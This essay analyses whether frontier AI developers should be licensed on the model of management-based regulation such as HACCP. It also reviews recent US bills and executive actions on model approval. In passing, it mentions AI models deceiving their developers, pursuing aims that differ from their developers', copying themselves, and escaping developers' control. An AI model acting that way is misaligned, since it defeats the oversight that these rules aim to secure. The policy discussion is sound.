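# Management-based regulation as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

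## What management-based regulation is and what a licence would add

Under management-based regulation, the law requires a firm to study the dangers of its own operations, write a plan for controlling them, and usually carry out the plan and keep records. The firm chooses the controls. US chemical plants have operated under such a rule since 1992, and US meat plants since the late 1990s. Australian workplace safety, US mining and British railways have also had management-based rules.

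Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have argued over whether companies should need a government licence to train the most capable AI models. If so, someone has to decide what a company must show to get one. One option is to require companies to show, roughly as meat plants do, that they know where their hazards are and have a working system for dealing with them. Older regimes that work this way are worth examining because they have a track record.

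### Planning, acting, output

The term comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or at the output of its actions. Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage and prescribes particular equipment, designs or steps. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage and sets a required result, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, but leaves the means to the firm. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. For example, to keep dangerous bacteria out of cooked beef, a government could specify the oven, set a maximum for Salmonella in the finished meat, or order the plant to work out where contamination could get in and what it will do about it.

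Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation depends on what the government can find out, and at what cost. A performance rule needs an output that the regulator can measure cheaply. A technology rule needs an industry whose firms are similar and whose methods change slowly, because otherwise the prescribed equipment is wrong for many firms and soon out of date for the rest. Chemical accidents are hard to regulate by performance because they are rare and no laboratory test exists for safe handling. Food processing is too varied for a technology rule. Even among makers of fruit juice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no two with the same ingredients, technique and premises. When an industry meets neither condition, firms know far more about their hazards than the government does, and the government is left to regulate their planning.

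This argument supports using management-based regulation in exactly the cases where the government knows least, but those are also the cases where an official will have the most trouble telling a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge this problem, calling the benefits "just potential" until the regulator can make firms plan properly and then act on their plans.

Regulators also combine types of regulation. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) added performance standards for E. coli and Salmonella to its management-based rule for meat, though in 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Salmonella standard exceeded the department's legal powers.

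### How HACCP works

The management-based rule for meat is HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). For most of the twentieth century, USDA inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is little use against microbes. In 1996 the USDA ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP. The system has seven parts, and the standard account of them is *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by NACMCF, a committee that advises the US food agencies. The document's running example is a plant that makes frozen cooked beef patties.

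The plant begins by assembling a team, drawing a flow diagram of the process and walking the production line to check the diagram. The team then conducts a hazard analysis. It lists everything that could make a patty dangerous, judges each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and keeps those that are reasonably likely to injure someone if nobody controls them. For patties, the list includes Salmonella and toxin-producing E. coli in the raw meat. If the team misses a hazard at this step, the plan will fail "regardless of how well it is followed".

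Next, the team looks for critical control points, the steps at which control is both possible and essential. Cooking is the critical control point for bacteria in patties. Each critical control point needs a critical limit, a value that separates safe from unsafe operation. To set this limit, the team must know roughly how many bacteria the raw patties carry, how much heat the bacteria can survive and which part of the patty warms up slowest. In the example, the team concludes that every patty needs heating equivalent to 155°F (about 68°C) for 16 seconds.

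Two plants with the same hazard can set different critical limits. One sets limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed, and the thickness and composition of the patty, which together ensure that the middle gets hot enough. The other measures the inside of the patties as they leave the oven and uses the 155°F and the 16 seconds themselves as its limits. Both approaches are acceptable. But a management-based rule gives a firm less freedom than the phrase "the firm chooses the controls" might suggest, because the guidelines call for a scientific basis for whatever limit the plant picks. USDA also publishes model plans as a starting point, and warns in its *HACCP Model for Full Cooked-Not Shelf Stable Roast Beef* that a plant may need more or fewer critical control points than the model has.

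Monitoring means checking that the limit is met, continuously if possible, and is usually done by the people who run the line. NACMCF advises against relying on testing the patties for bacteria, because results take too long and catching low levels of contamination would take more samples than a plant can normally manage. Temperature is quick to read, and scientists know how heat kills bacteria, so the plant can use temperature to judge whether cooking has killed them.

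The plan must also set out corrective actions in advance. If the temperature drops below the limit, the plant finds and fixes the cause, decides what to do with the affected patties and records what it did. Verification covers both whether the plan is sound and whether the plant follows it. To show that the plan is sound, the plant needs scientific grounds for its cooking time and temperature, and studies confirming that the oven delivers them to each patty. Under NACMCF's sample schedule, staff review the monitoring records every month, and independent experts who did not help write the plan review the whole system every year. Record-keeping, the seventh part, may be the most important for enforcement, since an inspector who visits occasionally has to judge the rest of the year from the paperwork.

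A US rule for chemical plants has the same structure. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management (PSM) standard. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, the standard requires a firm that holds more than a set quantity of certain chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write procedures for normal operation and emergencies, certify those procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

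### Duties to plan, to carry out and to disclose

HACCP and PSM each impose a planning duty, which requires firms to analyse risks and write a plan, and an implementation duty, which requires them to follow it. A law can impose the first without the second. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through their facilities, write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but it does not require them to carry out the plan. The theory behind the Act is that firms required to do this analysis will find reductions that save them money, and will make them for that reason. HACCP imposes both duties because regulators cannot sensibly rely on financial self-interest to prevent food poisoning. Investigators often cannot trace contaminated meat back to a plant, so the plant does not bear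 the full cost of its carelessness.

A duty to disclose is separate from a duty to plan. Massachusetts requires firms to write toxics plans but treats the plans as confidential. A law can also make a firm publish its accident rate without requiring a plan to reduce it. Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure rules by their purpose. They consider a rule an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to make managers notice and reduce the harm they cause, rather than to inform the public. This test is slightly awkward because legislators often want both. Publishing a plan also does not necessarily bind the firm to follow it.

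### What a licence is

Under an ordinary rule, a firm may go ahead without asking, and the regulator can penalise it only after finding a breach. Under a licensing system, the firm needs permission before it may act at all. The government can attach conditions to the licence and can suspend or withdraw it, which for a firm with a single line of business is a heavier threat than most fines. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), the paper that did most to set out the idea for AI, points to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already work this way.

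Licensing and management-based regulation can each exist without the other. A new drug is approved for sale based on tests of the drug, and a driver gets a licence by passing a driving test. A chemical plant comes under PSM if it holds enough of a listed chemical, and it needs no permit from OSHA. Management-based regulation also does not require prior approval, meaning a regulator's acceptance of a plan before the activity begins. Canada requires fish processors to get prior approval for their HACCP plans, but the United States does not. American meat plants can also put a HACCP plan into use before any official has approved it, though the plant is in violation if the plan later turns out to be inadequate.

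Whether AI developers should need a licence is a separate question from whether they should be subject to management-based regulation. A person can consistently support either and reject the other.

### Licensing a company or approving a model

The government could approve individual models or license the companies that develop them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes both kinds of permission in aviation, where a type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and a production certificate allows a manufacturer to build copies of it. Under model approval, the government would examine a particular model against some standard before the developer could train or release it. With a company licence, it would judge the developer instead, and the licence would cover the developer's models for as long as the developer met the conditions.

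Anderljung and colleagues say only, in a footnote, that "one could license either the activity or the entity". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss the choice at length in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, and think AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does afterwards, so it makes sense to regulate the drug. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the bank. They give examples of AI dangers that no inspection of a model would reveal, such as a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly and loses it to a foreign government, or one that fails to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems.

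Their paper discusses which firms a statute should cover (for example, any firm that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development) and which activities it should address. It takes no position on how strict the requirements should be, so it is not a case for licences.

The two kinds of permission also overlap more than they appear to in the aviation example. A company licence can require the developer to test every model before release. Permissions can also be tied to stages of development. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes two ways to do this. In one, a developer would need a single licence before starting work and would have to keep it through training and release. In the other, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it. A company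 licence is still distinct because the regulator approves the developer and does not have to approve each model.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put their number in the United States at five to ten in 2025, whereas PSM governs more than 25,000 facilities, according to Coglianese and Lazer. An agency might well be able to read every frontier developer's plans, even though it could never read those of every chemical plant.

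Leading developers have already written safety frameworks. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes these as documents that explain how a company assesses the catastrophic risks of its models and what internal processes it proposes for limiting them. The risks include cyberattacks, the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that act on their own. Like a HACCP plan, a safety framework contains a list of hazards, a way of measuring them and a set of controls.

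The comparison between a meat plant and an AI developer is weakest on measurement. A meat plant can use a temperature as a critical limit because the science connecting heat to dead bacteria is old and solid. A developer relies on evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Smith judged in January 2024 that the science of evaluation was still in its infancy, which would make a critical limit based on evaluations less reliable than one based on temperature.

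### How licensing entered the AI debate

The licensing debate took off in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he told the senators he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Altman (2023) was a little softer in his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Neither proposal specified whether the company or the model would hold the licence.

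In a paper published that July, Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring it for the models of the time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They suggested that a licence to deploy a model depend on meeting safety standards. For a licence to develop one, they suggested conditions that closely resemble management-based regulation: security against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

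In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further in the same direction. Their one-page outline, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. The licence would depend on the developer "maintaining risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting programs", and the body could audit applicants. This was an early proposal for a nearly complete management-based licence, but it gives no indication of how an auditor would tell an adequate risk management programme from an inadequate one.

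That was the high point. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to have safety plans but not licences. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts this with his proposal of two years before. Congress has since considered bills on risk-management frameworks and outside audits, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September 2026, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

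## The case for licensing AI developers on how they manage risk

Supporters of a management-based licence can argue that nobody can yet specify in law either the result a frontier AI developer must achieve or the steps that would achieve it. In their view, the developer is better placed than any official to work these out, but will not do enough of this work unless required to. They can conclude that the government should require the developer to submit its analysis and plan, check both, and refuse a licence if the plan is poor or the developer does not follow it.

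No one has set out this whole argument in one place. A general theory of regulation published in 2003 and three later works on AI provide most of it. The final step, from requiring developers to manage risk to licensing them only if they do, needs a separate argument.

### When management-based rules make sense

Coglianese and Lazer start by imagining a government that can research, write and enforce rules at no cost. Any type of rule would work for such a government. It could require exactly the right equipment in every factory and update the requirement with each new invention, or set exactly the right tax on every harmful output. Real governments have to pay for research and enforcement, so they need the type of rule that keeps those costs down in the industry they are regulating.

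Which type of regulation suits an industry depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure the harm and how uniform the industry is. The measurement can be indirect. For example, a regulator can calculate how much carbon dioxide a power station emits from the amount of fuel it burns. An industry counts as uniform only if most of its firms are alike and its technology is fairly stable.

The two conditions combine into four cases:

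- If the harm is cheap to measure and the industry is uniform, both performance rules and technology rules can work. Performance rules usually cost less, because each firm can look for the cheapest way to comply.
- If the harm is cheap to measure but the industry is varied, performance rules still work and technology rules do not.
- If the harm is costly to measure and the industry is uniform, the government can prescribe technology.
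- If the harm is costly to measure and the industry is varied, neither works well, which leaves management-based regulation.

Coglianese and Lazer also assume that a firm can usually find out how to prevent harm more cheaply than the government can, but has little reason to pay for the search or share what it finds.

They add two qualifications in footnotes that both matter for AI. First, failing the test does not rule out management-based regulation, because good management may sometimes achieve more than the available technology even in a uniform industry. Second, a regulator can apply the test separately to different parts of a problem, prescribing equipment for one hazard and requiring planning for another.

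### AI as a varied and fast-changing technology

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied for uniform technical rules and often too hard to monitor for performance rules to work. In their metaphor, a guardrail is a fixed barrier that works without anyone's attention, while a leash lets a dog explore but protects people only if someone is holding the other end.

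Most of Coglianese and Crum's evidence concerns how much AI systems vary. Companies use AI to screen for cancer, recommend films and steer cars, and each use can go wrong in its own way. Systems also differ in their network structure, training data and training settings, all of which can change how they behave, and developers keep altering all three. Coglianese and Crum note that a design rule could forbid developers to use race as an input, but a model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which can correlate with race.

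Performance rules work better when an AI system has a narrow use. Regulators can give an AI-assisted braking system the same test as any other brakes. A general-purpose model is harder to test because people use it for research, coding, drafting and much else. Coglianese and Crum think its harmful outputs will often be too numerous or too ill-defined for an outsider to monitor. Supporters of model approval are more hopeful that at least the gravest dangers can be measured.

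Under the management-based rules that Coglianese and Crum propose, regulators could inspect a firm's risk documents and outside auditors could review its plans. As an example of what a review might achieve, they discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road at night in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. However, the missing test is easy to identify after the accident, and they give no evidence that a reviewer would have identified it beforehand. Their evidence that management-based rules work comes from studies of pollution and food safety.

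They also allow for prescriptive rules where a danger is specific and the remedy is obvious. For instance, a law might require a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

Their argument covers AI across the whole economy, whereas a frontier licence would cover a small part of it. The difference between a film recommender and a cancer screener doesn't show that frontier developers differ from one another. But the point about general-purpose models does apply to frontier developers, because each sells a product with an enormous number of uses. Much of the variety that makes a uniform rule unworkable is therefore present within a single company.

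### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how detailed the law should be for frontier developers. A detailed rule might make developers test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol, while a principle might require only that they reduce risk to an acceptable level. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that governments start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently build up their own expertise. It also recommends moving towards detailed rules as good practice emerges.

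A principle, such as a duty to keep risk acceptable, differs slightly from a management-based rule because it loosely sets a result but does not in itself require a plan. The two are similar in practice, because the developer has to work out what the principle requires and then persuade a regulator that it has complied. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a good safety framework could be one way to comply. They would consider requiring a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, before a developer deploys a new frontier system. They also raise the possibility of regulators working permanently in developers' offices.

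One of their examples shows how quickly a detailed rule could become outdated. For several years, much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A regulator writing technical rules in that period might well have required this method. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. By contrast, rules on what developers must report about their models could already be specific.

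The recommendations depend on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues spell out:

- The risks are poorly understood and change fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are the best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are nonetheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
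- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, since they are few and rich.

Later work supports the assumptions about how young the field is. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technological change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares developers' frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gives the frameworks low scores. But Ziosi and colleagues also find that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often conflict with established risk management, which is a reason not to defer too much to the companies that invented them.

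The case depends most on the assumption that judging a plan is easier than writing the rules. Schuett and colleagues call it "significantly easier" and say that regulators can turn to independent experts when they lack the knowledge themselves. This is plausible for what a plan contains, since an official who could never have designed a test may still see that the developer ran it badly. It is less plausible for what a plan omits, because an official can notice a missing hazard only by already knowing about it or asking someone who does.

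Schuett and colleagues accept that detailed rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures existed and officials could spell them out, if outside researchers could improve those measures as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a key aim. They note that US nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and later became more principle-based, the reverse of the order they propose for AI.

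Schuett and colleagues also differ from Coglianese and Crum on how long the arrangement should last. Coglianese and Crum think AI will always need management-based regulation, while Schuett and colleagues expect detailed rules to replace much of it. The 2003 test favours the second view if the technology settles down, because good practice is easier to prescribe once it stops changing, but Coglianese and Crum are right if the technology never settles.

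### Why the company should hold the licence

A model cannot carry out a management plan, so a licence that depends on management naturally belongs to a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour regulating the company, but because, they argue, attempts to define a dangerous model in law keep failing.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the next generation of frontier models. Training computation is a much worse proxy for danger than fuel use is for carbon dioxide emissions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also perform better when given more time to reason, which a count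 of training operations does not capture.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law that refers directly to dangerous properties rewards developers for not looking for them, since finding them might bring a developer under the law. It is also hard to say when a model counts as new, because developers adapt and combine existing ones all the time. If the law applies to the company, whether a model is new matters much less. The developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs, and report major decisions in between.

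Some dangers come from combinations of models, and examining a single model would not reveal them. In one example, a developer's best model is a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company has such knowledge. Each may be tolerable alone, but whether anyone can use them together depends on the company's security and its procedures for internal use.

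According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), outside scrutiny of these companies largely consists of narrow technical work, such as tests by the research organisation METR for dangerous capabilities and by Apollo Research for deception. A licensing authority that looked at the whole company would also want to know who can copy the model files and who has the power to stop a release.

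Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to company-based regulation. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches the legal threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few firms. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the largest companies would miss many of the people who could do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based regulation might then be inadequate, though they think the companies with the most powerful models would still need it. A licence for frontier developers would also miss many of the people who could do harm with less advanced models.

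### A few companies with similar methods

Coglianese and Lazer treat a large number of firms under a rule as a sign that the firms differ. By that reasoning, American frontier developers seem poorly suited to management-based regulation because there are only a handful of them.

Their safety practices are also fairly similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most of their frameworks concentrate on the same few dangers and that many assess them in similar ways. The companies differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test and a danger threshold, and how drastic a response they promise. Some of these look like differences a regulator could settle by picking a number.

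Coglianese and Lazer's definition of a uniform industry requires stable technology as well as similar firms, and frontier AI technology is not stable. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, basically every other frontier developer copied o1's approach within months. The companies resembled one another before o1 and again after it, but a technical rule written for the earlier methods would have missed what made the later models capable. Several developers also changed their frameworks in 2025, adding sections on manipulation, on models whose aims differ from their developers' and on models that copy themselves.

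This reply reads the test correctly and preserves the case for management-based regulation, but the case is weaker than in food or chemicals. No regulator can write a suitable technical rule for each of thousands of different firms, but a well-staffed one could in principle rewrite its rules every year for a few similar firms that change quickly. Whether that is realistic depends on how fast the regulator can learn, so the argument depends largely on Schuett and colleagues' assumption that the regulator starts with limited expertise.

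Applying the test to each part of the problem seems more promising than applying it to the whole industry at once. Protecting model files from theft draws on older and more settled computer security practice, so prescriptive rules may suit it fairly soon. There is no settled practice for preventing a model from deceiving its developer. A licence could therefore set fixed requirements for security and leave the developer to plan how to prevent deception.

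### Whether developers still know more than the government

The case also depends on the developer knowing more about its risks than the government does. Frontier developers can learn about these risks first because they build the models and can test them before anyone else. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes how, in April 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five major banks about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the frontier developer Anthropic. Anthropic had declined to release the model publicly after its own testing showed that it could find hidden software flaws on a scale beyond any existing tool.

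The government has since begun to gather its own knowledge. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that an executive order signed on June 2, 2026 directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. On cyberattacks and weapons, those agencies may know things about attackers that no developer knows. If they can turn that knowledge into a reliable test, the argument for leaving these risks to company planning gets weaker.

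Officials may not have overtaken the developers yet. Later in June the government restricted access to Fable, another Anthropic model. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government relied on verbal evidence to justify the restriction, with no expert-led evaluation reported. Officials could have had the model evaluated in secret, but the episode hardly suggests that they had overtaken the developers.

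A deeper difficulty is that developers do not fully understand their own models, which Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers the core problem for regulators. A developer can know far more about its model than the government does and still know much less about it than a meat plant knows about a beef patty. Management-based regulation relies on what firms know, so requiring developers to plan cannot supply knowledge that nobody has.

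Coglianese and Crum think management-based rules are most useful where harms are ill-defined or hidden, because the rules can force firms to search for them. On this view, a licence would make developers produce new knowledge about risks as well as share what they already know. This is a good reason to require research and testing, but a weaker reason to trust a plan written before the results are in.

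### From a duty to a licence

Even if these arguments are right, they support only a duty to manage risk, not a licensing requirement. Coglianese and Crum mention regulatory approval of a firm's plan only as one of several stronger measures for cases such as systems known to have leaked sensitive information. Schuett and colleagues want close oversight and a power to correct bad practice, but they do not recommend a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention operating licences like those of nuclear plants only as the strictest option.

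To turn the duty into a licensing requirement, a law would have to require prior approval of a developer's plan, forbid developers without an accepted plan from training frontier models, and let the regulator suspend or withdraw permission from a developer that stopped following its plan.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual route. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case. Eventually each run might need a regulator's approval, much as rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments do. To license the company rather than approve each run, the regulator would also have to approve the developer's system for assessing and controlling its runs.

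The best reason to require a license is that a penalty is little use after a catastrophe. If a single badly managed training run could cause irreparable harm, the government needs the power to stop it beforehand. Advance review is also affordable because there are few developers.

Koonin doubts that the government would have enough leverage over AI developers. He sees merit in supervising them as examiners supervise banks, but banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which they cannot get elsewhere, while an AI developer could move abroad or publish its models. He would instead require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents. A government body could inspect these records and order a developer to reduce a risk. This is close to a management-based duty without a licence. A company with enormous data centres and many American customers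 would probably find it harder to leave than he suggests. His argument that no national licence can bind developers in other countries is stronger.

The United States now has something like a licensing system, but without requirements for how developers manage risk. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing models, and Koonin notes that its text rules out mandatory licensing. Ball nonetheless argues, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the scheme works as compulsory advance approval of models, and that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the scheme but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

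Under a management-based licence, developers would at least know what to prepare, though not necessarily how good the plan has to be. If the law requires them to keep risk "acceptable", they would also have to guess what the regulator will accept, at least until it has rejected a few plans and published its reasons.

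## The case for approving each model against government standards

Under a management-based licence, a developer proposes how it will keep risk acceptable, and a regulator decides whether the proposal is good enough. Many of the people now drafting AI law in Washington instead want the government to set a standard for each model or its safeguards, test against that standard, and block the release of any model that falls short.

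Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in August 2026 that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models, but the consensus is about implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and a developer can faithfully implement a weak one. A meat plant, by contrast, is in violation if its cooking temperature leaves Salmonella alive, even if it hits that temperature every time.

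ARI's complaint therefore applies to laws that accept any plan, and much less to a licence that a regulator can refuse because the plan is bad. But in a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and at least 17 other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, also asked for a law under which "the government, not AI companies" sets binding safety standards. A management-based licence does not meet that demand. The groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could really tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. If they are right, a regulator that starts from the developer's own risk analysis is relying on a company with good reason to play the risks down.

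Another, simpler argument is that good management does not guarantee a safe model. Nobody can predict exactly what a training run will produce, so a developer could fully follow an excellent plan and still end up with a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. Testing the model might reveal that danger even if an inspection of the company found nothing wrong.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals along these lines, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on who tests the models and whether a model must meet a binding standard.

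Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, comes closest to pure model approval. It would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a "full-on licensing regime", though the licence is for the model rather than the company. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would evaluate the models.

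The bill's central duty concerns results, because the regulator's decision is about a particular model. But Schiff has also shown interest in management. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Such monitors could see how a company makes decisions as well as what its models do. Approving models may lead a regulator to examine management anyway. Unless the regulator has a fixed result to check for, it has to judge the application as a whole, which probably includes how carefully the developer tested the model.

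The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. They released an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, even internal. The duties on developers all concern results. Their models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

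The same bill also contains substantial management-based requirements. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports. The sponsors describe the bill rather differently. Jacobs says Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise", while Maloy says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which is close to the idea behind a HACCP plan.

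The draft's most unusual provisions concern the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, could require companies to "specify" limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources going into them, may grow. Companies would then have to "adhere" to those limits. That looks like a planning duty followed by an implementation duty. CAISI could also require companies to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. This also concerns management, but it is closer to a technology rule, because a company would have to keep people in charge of its research and could not choose another control instead. Hashim and colleagues think the provisions would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

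The FRONTIER Act relies most on management-based regulation. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that, according to ArcaMax, would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's frontier oversight provisions as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared. The July bill would require developers to register, report, write a safety framework and undergo an annual audit, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also give the government an emergency power.

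According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July bill defined a frontier model by the threshold of 10^26 training operations, so it had the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in that measure. But it placed developers in the higher tiers based on their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates' spending. This is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, and it would make it harder for a company to avoid the higher tiers by splitting itself up.

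Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would answer mainly for how it manages risk until the government decided that one of its models was too dangerous. Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act consider the lack of fixed standards a strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers would do better. But verifiers would also find AI hard to measure. Their advantage is that they could update their tests faster than Congress can amend a statute, but they still couldn't check for a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

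Other proposals mix the same elements. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would combine a power to block models with a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. Unlike the three bills above, it would override state AI laws. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that Cantwell's plan calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Continuous testing makes sense because people can give a model new tools after its release, and an approval based on its earlier capabilities may soon be out of date.

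### How the government holds back models now

The government already holds back some releases. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. That approach grew out of the voluntary testing scheme in the June 2026 executive order.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, so the government needs another legal basis for stopping a release. In announcing a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, Rep. Lieu's office says the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Any company that saw this happen to a competitor has good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

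Critics call this licensing without stated criteria because a developer may need the government's agreement but have no public standard to meet. In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed how the review works, what counts as a frontier model, and whether the scheme is truly voluntary as open questions. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, noted that the completed framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

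Some of the secrecy is defensible. Publishing the questions in the order's classified benchmark of hacking abilities would help attackers and let developers train their models specifically for the test. But the government could keep the questions secret and still say what results would lead it to hold back a model. Unless it does, a developer whose model is held back cannot tell whether to change the model, strengthen the safeguards or argue with the officials. Competitors and courts also cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

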